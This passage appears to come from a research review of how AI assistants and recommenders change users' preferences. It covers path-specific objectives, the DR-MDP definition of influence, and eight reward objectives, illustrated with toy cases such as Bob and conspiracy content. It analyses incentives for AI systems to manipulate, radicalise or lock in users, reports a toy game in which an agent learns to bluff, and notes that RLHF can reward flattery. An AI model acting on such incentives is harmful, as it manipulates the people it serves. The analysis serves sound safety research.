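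Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of an influence incentive covers such side effects. They imagine an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent gains nothing from changing anyone's preferences, but its random actions may still make those preferences develop differently than if it had done nothing. They count this as an incentive for influence, whereas the test from *Agent Incentives* would not. Carroll and colleagues add that work aimed only at direct incentives assumes that accidental side effects are generally less harmful than deliberate influence.

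Farquhar and colleagues call that assumption stability, and they admit that it is hard to prove. No number of good outcomes from ordinary behaviour can establish it, because a single bad one would refute it. Anything that can be manipulated is also unstable under some conceivable behaviour, so the question is how often ordinary behaviour causes harm. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting, given her present world view, would also radicalise her. A recommender trained only to get the next click would radicalise her even though it gained nothing from the change.

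A path-specific objective might not stop AI assistants from changing their users' preferences. In the four-week ChatGPT experiment, the shift towards confiding in AI might have been a side effect of helpful replies or the result of training that rewarded attachment, and the trial wasn't designed to tell these apart. If it was a side effect, such an objective would not have prevented it.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

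The score U(a, Z(ā)) pairs one action by the agent with the preferences the user would have had after a different action, and the two never occur together. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains that to observe such a combination for one person, researchers would have to give her the default, record the result, then start again with the same person and give her the alternative while holding the recorded result in place. They normally can't start again with the same person, because having had the default changes her.

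Statisticians have studied this problem for years when asking how much of a drug's effect passes through some intermediate change in the body. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) concludes that the answers rest on assumptions that no study design can guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic about one-step effects, which they regard as identifiable, meaning that ideal experimental data would determine them. Their diagrams assume that the chance factors behind different variables are independent. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) calls this a strong assumption, because it also implies independence between what happens in situations that can't both occur. The paper's test can catch some violations, but not those that concern only the situation that didn't happen.

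With more than one step, independent chance factors are no longer enough. Suppose an assistant opens Monday's conversation with either a plain greeting (the default) or a warm one. After either greeting, half of the users talk about their personal lives and half about work. On Tuesday, each user prefers the topic she discussed on Monday, and the assistant returns to that topic. The assistant earns a point when the topic matches the user's preference, so it earns a point from every user under either greeting.

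The path-specific score for the warm greeting combines Monday's topic after the warm greeting with Tuesday's preference after the plain one. If the same people open up after both greetings, topic and preference always match and the score is 1. If each person opens up after one greeting and talks about work after the other, topic and preference never match and the score is 0. An experiment that gave each greeting to a million randomly chosen users would produce identical data in both cases.

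The problem is that Monday's topic affects Tuesday's reward in two ways. It determines what the assistant talks about, which the objective counts, and it shapes the user's preferences, which the objective leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues cite Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, who proved in 2005 that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if such a variable exists.

Further assumptions can determine the score. If each user's reaction to one greeting were independent of her reaction to the other, the score would be 0.5. Independence is implausible for real people, since someone who confides after a plain greeting will probably confide after a warm one too. A designer who forecasts preferences in advance and draws each user's from the forecast also gets 0.5, which is wrong for both of the populations above. A simulation doesn't need these assumptions, because the designer can run the same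 user with each greeting, using the same random numbers both times.

More recent statistical work still requires assumptions. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) rewrites the unobservable quantity as an average of ordinary effects within groups of people who differ in susceptibility. Estimating those effects from data requires further assumptions, for example that the marker of susceptibility is unrelated to the outcome once the treatment, the intermediate variable and people's background are known.

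This limit matters most in long interactions because each exchange adds another variable like Monday's topic. Someone who sends an assistant 20 messages a day sends 7,300 in a year, and each can affect both the next conversation and what she wants. The designers can randomise people to a year with or without the assistant, but that shows them only the two real outcomes. The score also requires a hypothetical third, in which Nora's chat history is full of conversations about free time but her preferences are those of someone who never had them. To calculate it, the designers would need a model of how each conversation changes a person, and they would have no experiment to check it against. Slow changes in values happen over periods this long, so the method is weakest where influence may matter most.

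### Later uses and criticisms

*MONA* (2025) applies the same arrow-following test to a simpler remedy. The remedy is to train an agent on the immediate result of each action and an approval score that takes the longer term into account. In the diagram, this agent has no control incentive over any later state, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one over all of them. Designers don't have to decide which states are delicate or estimate any baseline preferences. But the agent can't learn from later results, even harmless ones, and it can still shift users' preferences as a side effect, as the myopic recommender did in the 2022 simulation.

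*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses path-specific objectives to prevent deception in two toy games. In the first, the agent is strong 90% of the time and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the agent's move but not its strength, then decides whether to attack. The ordinary agent always defends, so it bluffs when weak. Sahbane and colleagues removed the effect of the agent's move on the opponent's decision during training, and the agent learned to retreat when weak.

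In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, one player sees a hidden number and signals it to another, who bets on it. The first player earns points only through that bet, so when the effect of the signal was removed, nothing it did could change its reward, and it learned nothing. The researchers conclude that the method rules out teaching and persuasion along with deception. Their alternative checks each policy for deception and rejects those that fail. It produced honest and successful play in both games, but it depends on having a precise definition of deception. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a bad change in preferences, which is why Farquhar and colleagues avoided needing one.

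Ashton and Franklin's objection about welcome changes also applies to teaching, and they raise it against both path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty. Someone who asks a recommender to help her enjoy opera would get recommendations that suit the tastes she would have had anyway. The recommender would get no extra reward if she came to love opera, so it would have no incentive to choose the recordings most likely to win her over.

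## Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes and their definition of influence

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper defines influence in a way that researchers could apply to any system, however it was trained. The definition builds on their extension of the Markov decision process to people whose preferences change. The 2022 penalty and the path-specific objective are training methods, each with its own estimate of the preferences a user would have had, and neither provides such a general definition.

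### A model in which the person can change

They call the extended model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

As in the standard model, S is the set of states of the outside world and A is the set of actions the AI system can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes everything about the person that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the transition probabilities from one step to the next, and R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

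The transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state together, given the current ones and the system's action. If Nora's assistant books her a free Friday, her calendar (s) changes, and the free day may change how she feels about work (θ). Her feelings about work then affect which meetings she accepts, which changes the calendar again. The rule also covers everything that would change her without the assistant, such as turning 40.

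The standard model gives each step one score, while a DR-MDP gives it one score for each cognitive state. This is because every R_θ scores every action, including actions the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, when Nora is rested, she can rate what the assistant should do when she is exhausted, and vice versa.

A designer could instead add Nora's cognitive state to the ordinary state and keep a single reward function, but Carroll and colleagues saw little gain in this. On the most natural reading, each step would be scored only by Nora as she is at that step, which implicitly settles whose opinion counts. On any other reading, whose opinion counts would remain an open question, and the notation would make it harder to discuss.

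Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function informally, as whatever the best available learning technique would output if applied to her now. This output can reflect more than her preferences. For example, it may imply that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that a user who clicks on clickbait likes it. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to count hunger or a new belief as a change in someone's reward function. But they consider it very hard to separate such factors from preferences, so they let whoever uses the model decide what counts.

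Where the designer draws the boundary between s and θ affects what counts as influence. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a user that grapefruit interferes with her medication, and she stops wanting grapefruit in her shopping basket. If the designer puts her beliefs in θ, the assistant has changed her reward function. If her beliefs are in s, her reward function has stayed the same, because she never wanted food that interferes with her medication.

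### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues' main example has only one outside state, so only Bob can change. He is either in his natural cognitive state or in an influenced one, in which he believes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI system can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

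| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to be shown the content, even at future times when he has become a believer. Influenced Bob wants to be shown it, even at times when he might have stopped believing. Over five steps, natural Bob gives 50 points to always doing nothing and −500 to always showing the content. Influenced Bob gives these policies −500 and 500, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

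A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could have. Carroll and colleagues count only cognitive states that the person could reach under at least one policy, which excludes unattainable ideals. If natural and influenced Bob agreed on the best policy, the model would be unambiguous even if they scored that policy very differently. They disagree, so someone has to decide whose reward function to use, and the model alone doesn't determine that choice.

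Carroll and colleagues defend their numbers, on which the ambiguity may depend, as scores Bob could plausibly report if asked in each cognitive state. A man who despises conspiracy theories may be especially keen not to see any if he ever becomes a believer. Bob's conversion is also plausible. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that language models can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Bob's recovery is less realistic, because a single step without the content restores his old self completely.

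### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will probably side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues' second example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised at the next step, or leave her alone, and she stays tired. When tired, Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants nudges even for times when she will be tired and resent them.

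Diana's case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Yet here many people would side with the person she becomes and approve of the nudge. If leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana are both right, no rule based only on the mathematics can be right about both, because it must give the same answer for identical inputs. Carroll and colleagues concede that Diana's case is debatable, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

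One reply is that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the content was true or whether Diana had signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could record everything relevant or get people to express it as scores. The reply still has some force, because readers who judge Bob and Diana differently are using facts like these, and a system would need them too to treat the two differently. Measuring influence can't replace these facts, because the trainer changes Diana exactly as much as the conspiracy content changes Bob.

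Another limit is that R_θ scores an action and the outside states before and after it, but not the change in the person. Bob can object to conspiracy content but not to becoming a believer, although in his example the two always go together. A user who enjoys reading about conspiracy theories but doesn't want to start believing them couldn't express that if the same article converted her on some days and not on others. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that reward functions can also score transitions between cognitive states. People could then state the kind of meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn.

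### Influence as a departure from natural reward evolution

The definition of influence requires something to compare a system with. Carroll and colleagues assume that there is an inaction policy, written π_noop (for "no operation"), which always takes an action that does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the paths (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}) that the person could follow under this policy, where H is the number of steps. It is a distribution because chance events can send the same person down different paths. A policy π influences the reward if

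P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

If Bob starts out in his natural state, he stays in it under inaction, so a policy of always showing him conspiracy content influences him. If he starts out as a believer, he believes for one step under inaction and then returns to his natural state. The same policy would keep him a believer. The definition counts this lock-in as influence, even though his cognitive state never changes, because it would have changed under inaction.

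The definition has no separate term for a person's own drift. It doesn't need one, because the transition rule produces that drift under both policies being compared. Suppose a user puts career above family, and without the assistant she has a 20% chance each year of permanently reversing this ranking. The table shows the probability of each path her ranking could take over two years, under inaction and with three different assistants.

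| Path | Inaction | Assistant that doesn't affect the ranking | Assistant that raises the yearly chance to 30% | Assistant that prevents any reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses in year one | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Reverses in year two | 16% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Never reverses | 64% | 64% | 49% | 100% |

With the assistant that doesn't affect the ranking, 36% of users like her would reverse it within two years, but the assistant has no influence because the column matches inaction exactly. With the assistant that raises the chance of a reversal, 51% would reverse it. Of those 51 points, 36 would also occur under inaction, and the other 15 are the assistant's influence. The assistant that prevents any reversal also has an influence, although none of its users change.

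Carroll and colleagues cite a review by economists that lists seven sources of preference change, including habit formation, maturation and social influences. Under this definition, a researcher doesn't have to separate these sources as long as they act the same way with and without the system. If the system makes one of them stronger or weaker, the difference counts as influence.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If doing nothing is also optimal, there is no incentive, even if training happens to produce a different optimal policy that does influence the person. Because a trial of a deployed assistant tests only one policy, it can detect influence but can't establish whether the training objective created an incentive for it.

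The definition doesn't measure the size or direction of influence. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues add a rough notion of direction. An objective creates an incentive towards a cognitive state if that state is the most likely one at the end under any best policy but not under inaction. If an assistant's best policy raised someone's chance of becoming a believer from 5% to 45%, its objective wouldn't count as creating an incentive towards belief, because she would still be more likely not to believe. *Constructive Alignment* measures the size of influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences under a policy and under a chosen reference policy.

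### Constructed cases that test the definition

The following cases are invented, with numbers chosen to show where the definition works and where it fails.

Suppose half of an assistant's users put career first and half put family first, and none would change without the assistant. The assistant reverses every user's ranking. Anonymous surveys before and after the change would both show an even split, and a randomised trial that compared only the final shares would show no effect. The distance between expected preferences, calculated over all users together, would also be zero.

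The DR-MDP definition detects this change because it compares whole paths. Under inaction, users stay with career or family, whichever they started with, while with the assistant they switch to the other. The published model starts from one known cognitive state, so a researcher would run the comparison separately for each half of the users, and both halves would show influence.

The definition fails in a different version of the case. All users start out putting career first, and in March each learns whether she has won a promotion, which half of them do. Without the assistant, those who win it keep putting career first and the others switch to family. The assistant doesn't affect who wins, but it encourages the disappointed users to try again and makes the promoted ones think about what they will have to give up for the new job. As a result, the promoted users switch to family and the others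 keep putting career first.

In both worlds, half the users keep their ranking and half switch at the same time. The two distributions of paths are identical, so there is no influence under the definition, even though every user ends up with the opposite ranking from the one she would have in the other world. A researcher could detect the influence by comparing promoted users across the two worlds, but the definition covers only cognitive states, not outside events such as promotions. The comparison works because employers record promotions and the assistant can't affect them. If something private and unrecorded determined who would switch, a researcher would have no groups to compare.

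In another case, an assistant helps a user apply for a job abroad and raises her chance of getting it from 10% to 30%. If she moves, she has a 60% chance of coming to value independence more than living near her family. If she stays, the chance is 10%. The overall probability of this change is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%, without the assistant and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%, with it. This increase of 10 percentage points counts as influence even if the assistant never mentions family or independence.

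Influence that passes through life events counts in full, as with the colleague Nora got to know at the lunchtime class, because the transition rule covers the world and the person together. But this definition is too broad to test whether the assistant did anything wrong. Nora asked for help with a job application, and living abroad then changed what she wanted. Any assistant that is good at such tasks will change what happens to people, and so change what they want. If its designers prohibited all influence, this assistant could hardly help her get the job.

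Carroll and colleagues don't think all influence is bad. They mention tutoring systems and therapy chatbots as products whose main value may come from changing people.

A researcher might try to remove the part that passes through the job by comparing only people who moved abroad. This gives the right answer in the example because 60% of them change with or without the assistant. It could mislead with real people. Those who got the job only because of the assistant may differ from those who would have got it anyway, perhaps by being less confident or less attached to home, and this could affect how much living abroad changes them.

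The definition also misses influence when the user would otherwise have turned to a competitor. Suppose two companies sell equally persuasive assistants. In a year, 20% of people who use neither come to prefer spending their evenings alone, compared with 50% of people who use either one. If one company withdrew its product, all its customers would switch to the other. Under the definition, each company's influence is therefore zero, although the two products together have changed the preferences of 30 in every 100 users.

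A DR-MDP can produce either figure, depending on what the modeller assumes happens under inaction. The influence is zero if the user of a silent assistant goes to the competitor, and 30 points if the model contains no competitor. Someone choosing between the two products has reason to care about the zero figure, because switching would make no difference to her. A government deciding whether to restrict such products would need the 30-point figure.

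Having an inactive system also differs from having no system. Carroll and colleagues want to know how a person would have developed without the system, but their formula compares the system with one that is present and does nothing. Someone who confides in an assistant and gets no answer may feel worse than someone who never had an assistant.

The last case is a variant of Nora's year in which all her friends use assistants too. With no AI, her score for free time would have risen from 40 to 50. If only her friends used assistants, their changed views would change hers, and her score would reach 58. With her own assistant as well, it reaches 60. Her assistant's influence is 2 points, and the 8 points that came through her friends count as her own drift because they would have occurred without her assistant. But if one company's system serves the whole group and inaction means serving none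 of them, its influence on Nora is 10 points.

A trial that randomly assigned assistants to individuals would estimate about 2 points, because people in the control group would have friends who use AI. Assigning whole groups of friends would bring the estimate closer to 10, though the groups would still live among other people who use AI. The more widely people use assistants, the more AI-caused change will be counted as drift in this kind of trial.

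Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could describe a society, with a changing reward function that represents its combined preferences. This would make shared changes visible. But combined preferences could hide a swap like the one between career and family, and researchers have no second society without AI from which to estimate the natural evolution of its preferences.

### What counts as doing nothing

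Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions assume an inaction policy and that it is hard to say what this policy would be in practice. In one of their examples, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations. Neither option is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues treat news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, to show it by default, and they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If they had treated clickbait as the default, her disillusionment would have counted as natural evolution, and showing her news would have counted as influence.

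They point to a similar dispute over algorithmic amplification, the extent to which a platform's algorithm spreads some content more than a neutral system would. Perhaps the most common baseline in that research is a reverse-chronological feed, which isn't neutral because it favours whoever posts most often. Other studies have used a different recommender, no platform at all or, as in the 2022 simulation, random recommendations. For an assistant, the comparable baselines might be a search engine, an older version of the same model or no assistant, and each could give a different figure for influence on the same user.

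*Constructive Alignment* leaves the reference policy open and adds that the appropriate baseline depends partly on a person's cultural and developmental context. A baseline that suits a 45-year-old may be wrong for a 15-year-old, whose preferences would be changing quickly anyway.

Carroll and colleagues argue that their definition is useful for theory even where inaction is hard to specify, and they recommend being especially cautious about influence in such settings. The advice is sensible, but the definition gives the least practical help with systems like chatbots, where it is unclear what counts as inaction.

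### Learning cognitive states from data

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that they know all of a person's possible reward functions and the probabilities of moving between them. An appendix outlines how researchers might learn these from data. They would recruit many different people, sort them by cognitive state and learn one reward function for each group. They would then estimate the probabilities from records of people using the system over time.

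The procedure assumes that researchers can observe each person's cognitive state, and that people in the same state respond to the system in the same way. The 2022 recommender study, which Carroll and colleagues describe as the closest existing work, avoided having to observe cognitive states only by assuming a rule for how people make choices.

Two lonely users might agree on the score for every reply, but one might be far easier to persuade. Researchers would then have to include persuadability in the cognitive state θ, and each added trait leaves fewer people in each state. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 possible states, so a study of 10,000 people would have an average of about ten in each. Twenty traits make more than a million states, and nearly all of them would be empty.

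The records must also cover every kind of transition, including those under inaction, which a company's logs of its own users don't contain.

Leaving θ out of the model doesn't prevent influence either. In another appendix, Carroll and colleagues argue that if the interaction history reveals enough about a person's cognitive state, a system can learn to respond to that state without representing θ explicitly. With enough varied training data, the system would behave much as if its designers had modelled changing preferences, and it could have the same incentives to influence people.

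Carroll and colleagues believe that the difficulty of learning θ strengthens their conclusion, because natural and influenced Bob would still disagree even if we knew everything about both. This argument applies to deciding which Bob to serve, but not to measuring how much the system changed him. If researchers agreed on what inaction means and knew the transition rule, they could simulate Bob with and without the system and compare the results. Not knowing θ and its dynamics is therefore a large part of the measurement problem.

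## Eight answers to whose preferences should judge the assistant

A designer who models someone with a DR-MDP still has to choose which version of that person scores the assistant's actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice, which they call objectives. Six roughly match existing systems or earlier proposals, and the researchers devised the other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD.

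In the formulas below, r_θ(t), short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give step t. The person is in state θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H after the last of H steps. P_noop is a probability under the inaction policy. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the best policy is the one with the highest average total.

| Objective | What the best policy maximises |
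|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_{θ_t}(t) |
| Final reward | Σ r_{θ_H}(t) |
| Initial reward | Σ r_{θ_0}(t) |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) · r_θ(t) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_{θ_t}(t), using only policies that don't influence the person |
| Myopic reward | r_{θ_t}(t), for the current step alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_{θ*}(t), for one chosen state θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as inaction |

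Carroll and colleagues test these objectives on examples as small as Bob's, which can show that an objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people.

### The person at each step

Real-time reward judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, on the view that only their present self has to live through it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences when they see the item.

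Bob starts in his natural state, in which he scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. The first piece of content turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further piece at 100.

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over one or two steps the system does best by leaving Bob alone, and from three steps on it does best by converting him. (One of the paper's appendix tables lists converting Bob as optimal at every horizon, which these scores contradict for one and two steps.)

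Someone might defend this result by arguing that if believing Bob really enjoys the content that much, his pleasure may outweigh the discomfort of a single step. This defence assumes that 100 points from one Bob and 10 from another measure the same thing, but philosophers and economists dispute whether the scores of different selves can be compared at all. A critic could also say that natural Bob should have scored his objection more strongly to match the length of the interaction. But believing Bob could then raise his scores in reply, and the two would keep raising their scores to outweigh each other.

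Another example in the appendix avoids this dispute because both versions of the person would rather the system did nothing. The first version scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores them at 25 and 20. Influence puts the person in the second state for the next step, and inaction puts them in the first. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, which is the best policy under real-time reward. The system gains by turning the person into someone who scores both actions higher, though neither version wants it to.

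### What the horizon theorem covers

From the calculations for Bob, influence seems to become worthwhile once the interaction is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a limited class of cases. In these cases, the person has exactly two cognitive states, uninfluenced (θ_u) and influenced (θ_i), and nothing happens by chance. She starts in θ_u and moves to θ_i only if the system takes a particular action in a particular outside state, and she can't change back.

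Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an endless interaction starting from outside state s and cognitive state θ. Let s_0 be the starting state, s′ the outside state just after the influence, and Π_u the set of policies that never influence her. If some policy π and some positive number ε satisfy

r̄(π, s′, θ_i) − max_{π′ ∈ Π_u} r̄(π′, s_0, θ_u) > ε

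then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon H. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the influenced person than it ever could from the uninfluenced one, then with enough steps every best policy will influence her.

The proof works because the system takes the penalty for influence only once but collects the gain at every later step. For large h, the lead after h steps is more than εh, which eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. A stronger objection therefore delays the point at which influence becomes worthwhile but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Bob could never recover his old views. With his original objection of −100, converting him gives a higher total score from the third step. If he scored the first piece of content at −1,000 instead, this would happen from the 13th step, and at −10,000 from the 113th.

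The theorem doesn't cover Bob as originally described, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. It also doesn't cover people who would change by themselves, since in this class only the system's action can change anyone. It therefore can't show how an incentive to influence people would interact with their own drift.

The theorem also requires the two averages to differ. In one of the paper's examples, influencing the person earns 1 point at every step. Without influence, the first step earns a fraction of a point (say 0.5) and later steps alternate between 2 and 0. Both averages are 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Influence earns more over one step (1 against 0.5), less over two (2 against 2.5) and more over three (3 against 2.5), and the best choice keeps alternating as steps are added.

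The theorem doesn't distinguish harmful from welcome influence either. A language tutor whose pupils come to love reading in Spanish could meet its condition, as the system that converts Bob does.

### Looking one step ahead

If long horizons cause the trouble, designers could use myopic reward, which makes the system ignore the future. But the myopic recommender in the 2022 simulation still shifted its users' preferences.

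In the clickbait example, where clickbait disillusions users and news stands in for doing nothing, such a shift also reduces the system's later reward. Suppose a trusting user scores clickbait at 7 and news at 6, while a disillusioned user, who stays disillusioned, scores them at 1 and 2. The myopic recommender shows clickbait first, because 7 is higher than 6, and then shows news to the now disillusioned user. Over three steps it earns 7 + 2 + 2 = 11, whereas showing only news would have earned 18.

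A longer horizon helps here, since a recommender that counts all three steps shows clickbait only on the last one (6 + 6 + 7 = 19). Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender that plans further ahead could also find strategies that take longer to work, such as building a compulsive habit, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive.

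It can also be unclear whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video service always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It makes one choice at a time, but its predictions depend on what it will recommend afterwards. Each time it is retrained, it learns from sessions its previous version produced and chooses slightly better. Carroll and colleagues argue that under idealised conditions this cycle ends with the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real platforms don't fully meet these conditions, because their predictions contain errors, their users and catalogues keep changing, and they filter the results before showing them.

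### Judging in hindsight

Final reward evaluates everything that happened by the preferences the person has at the end of the interaction. A good reason to do this is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. But the objective doesn't account for how they came to hold those preferences.

In Bob's case, the incentive to influence him appears even with a single step. If the system shows him the content, he becomes a believer and scores that step at 100. If it does nothing, he remains natural Bob and scores it at 10. Over three steps, the totals are 300 and 30. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche for influence incentives" because Bob's earlier preferences don't count.

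They compare final reward with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. A rater reads the whole reply before scoring it, so the later sentences may have won her over by the time she judges the opening ones. Flattery, a confident tone and leaving out awkward facts can all raise the score. RLHF can also be described as myopic, since each reply counts as one step and training usually optimises only the rating of the next reply. Which description fits depends on whether the modeller treats a step as a fragment of a word or as a whole reply.

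### Keeping one judge throughout

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. It seems safe from manipulation because the system can't change preferences recorded beforehand.

Judging by Bob's starting scores protects natural Bob, because the best policy is then to do nothing. But if Bob is already a believer when the interaction begins, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. The result is lock-in, since the system would work to restore his belief if he lost it by chance. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him believing, he will probably ask for more of that content.

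Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a cooking game, in which a robot and a person make onion soup together. The person starts out enjoying only one job, carrying plates, but doing a job makes her like it more. After she delivers one onion, her enjoyment is split equally between onions and plates, and she wants to divide the work differently. A robot that serves her initial preferences would stop her from delivering that first onion, even when delivering it would improve their score. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to get her to deliver onions, because each plate of soup needs three and onion work therefore gives her more to enjoy. It could block the plates until she starts delivering onions.

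An assistant judged by initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he dislikes it.

In the paper, the poet scores his life at −10 per step. Suppose that ambitious Derek would score each step spent as a poet at 10 and every other step at 0, and that Derek gives up poetry and recovers his ambition as soon as the assistant stops encouraging him. Over three steps of encouragement, he spends the second and third as a poet. Ambitious Derek's total is then 20, compared with 0 for inaction, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. Derek the poet would score the same two steps at −20. Over 20 steps, the totals would be 190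 and −190, and the objective would not penalize the assistant for the poet's unhappiness.

Final reward does no better in Derek's case. The policy that scores best under it encourages him at every step except the last, so that he slips back into his old ambition and then approves of having been a poet.

Privileged reward also keeps a single judge, but the designer picks it, perhaps as the person's best self. One version is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective is sound if the designer picks well, but picking well is the hard part. Natural Bob may seem the right choice and tired Diana the wrong one. Choosing ambitious Derek gives the same result as initial reward, so even a judge whom everyone admires can lead the person into a life he dislikes.

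### The person who would have developed anyway

Natural-shifts reward depends on separating a person's own drift from the system's influence. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. The designers calculate how likely each cognitive state would be if the system took no action, and weight each state's score by that probability. The objective is meant to avoid lock-in, because the preferences used for scoring change as the person's would have, and to avoid manipulation, because the assistant can't affect those preferences.

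Suppose the user starts out ranking career above family and has a 20% chance each year of permanently reversing that ranking. Each year the assistant can help her either work overtime or keep her evenings free. She scores help that matches her ranking at 10 and the other kind at 0, and neither kind affects her chance of changing.

| Year | Chance that she still puts career first | Score for overtime | Score for free evenings |
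|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 64% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 51% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The best policy is to help with overtime for four years and switch to free evenings in the fifth. Optimizing initial reward would have meant helping with overtime permanently, so this is an improvement. But the policy is based on the average user. Someone who reversed her ranking in the second year would still get help with overtime until the fifth, and someone who never reversed it would then get free evenings that she doesn't want.

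The weighting also requires comparing scores from different selves. If the version who puts family first scored free evenings at 100 instead of 10, the assistant would switch in the second year, because 20% of 100 is 20 and overtime scores 8. The switch would result entirely from the scale that version uses, since everyone's chance of changing would stay the same.

Designers could recalculate the forecast at every step from the person's present state, as the path-specific method does, so that the assistant would notice when she had changed. But this creates a new problem in Bob's case. Suppose his friends have turned him into a believer. Under inaction he would believe for one more step and then recover, so the assistant judges the next step by his preferences as a believer and all later steps by his natural ones. The best plan over three steps is to show conspiracy content once and then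 do nothing, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But the content keeps Bob a believer after the first step, so the assistant makes the same plan again and shows him another piece. This repeats at every step, and Bob never recovers.

Natural-shifts reward can also create an incentive to influence someone who is developing well without help. Without the assistant, Derek would remain an ambitious man who writes no poetry, so every step is judged by his ambitious preferences. Three steps of encouragement total 20 and inaction totals 0, the same as under initial reward. The assistant therefore turns him into an unhappy poet who no longer has the preferences it was trying to satisfy.

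The clickbait example fails in the same way. A user who sees only news stays trusting, so the trusting user judges every step. She scores three steps of clickbait at 7 each, for a total of 21, and three steps of news at 18 in total. The recommender therefore shows clickbait at every step, although the real user becomes disillusioned and would score those steps at 7 + 1 + 1 = 9.

The baseline is exactly right in both examples, so better estimates of the person's own drift would change nothing. The objective prevents the system from gaining by changing the preferences used to judge it, but it doesn't discourage the system from changing the person. It also leaves out whatever influenced people think, so it ignores Derek's dislike of his new life, which is an effect of influence. This excludes opinions produced by manipulation, as intended, but it excludes justified complaints too.

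### Real-time reward without influence

Constrained real-time reward combines two of the earlier ideas. The person judges each step as she is at the time, but the designers allow only policies that satisfy

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

This answer prohibits whatever the definition counts as influence. Since the system then can't influence the person, her present opinion should be safe to use for judging it.

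When the constraint still lets the system act, the objective works very well. In the career example, the assistant helps each user according to her current ranking and scores 10 every year, or 50 over five years. The best policy under natural-shifts reward would give users an average satisfaction of only 35.4 over the same period. The constrained assistant also avoids lock-in and manipulation, and it responds to individuals.

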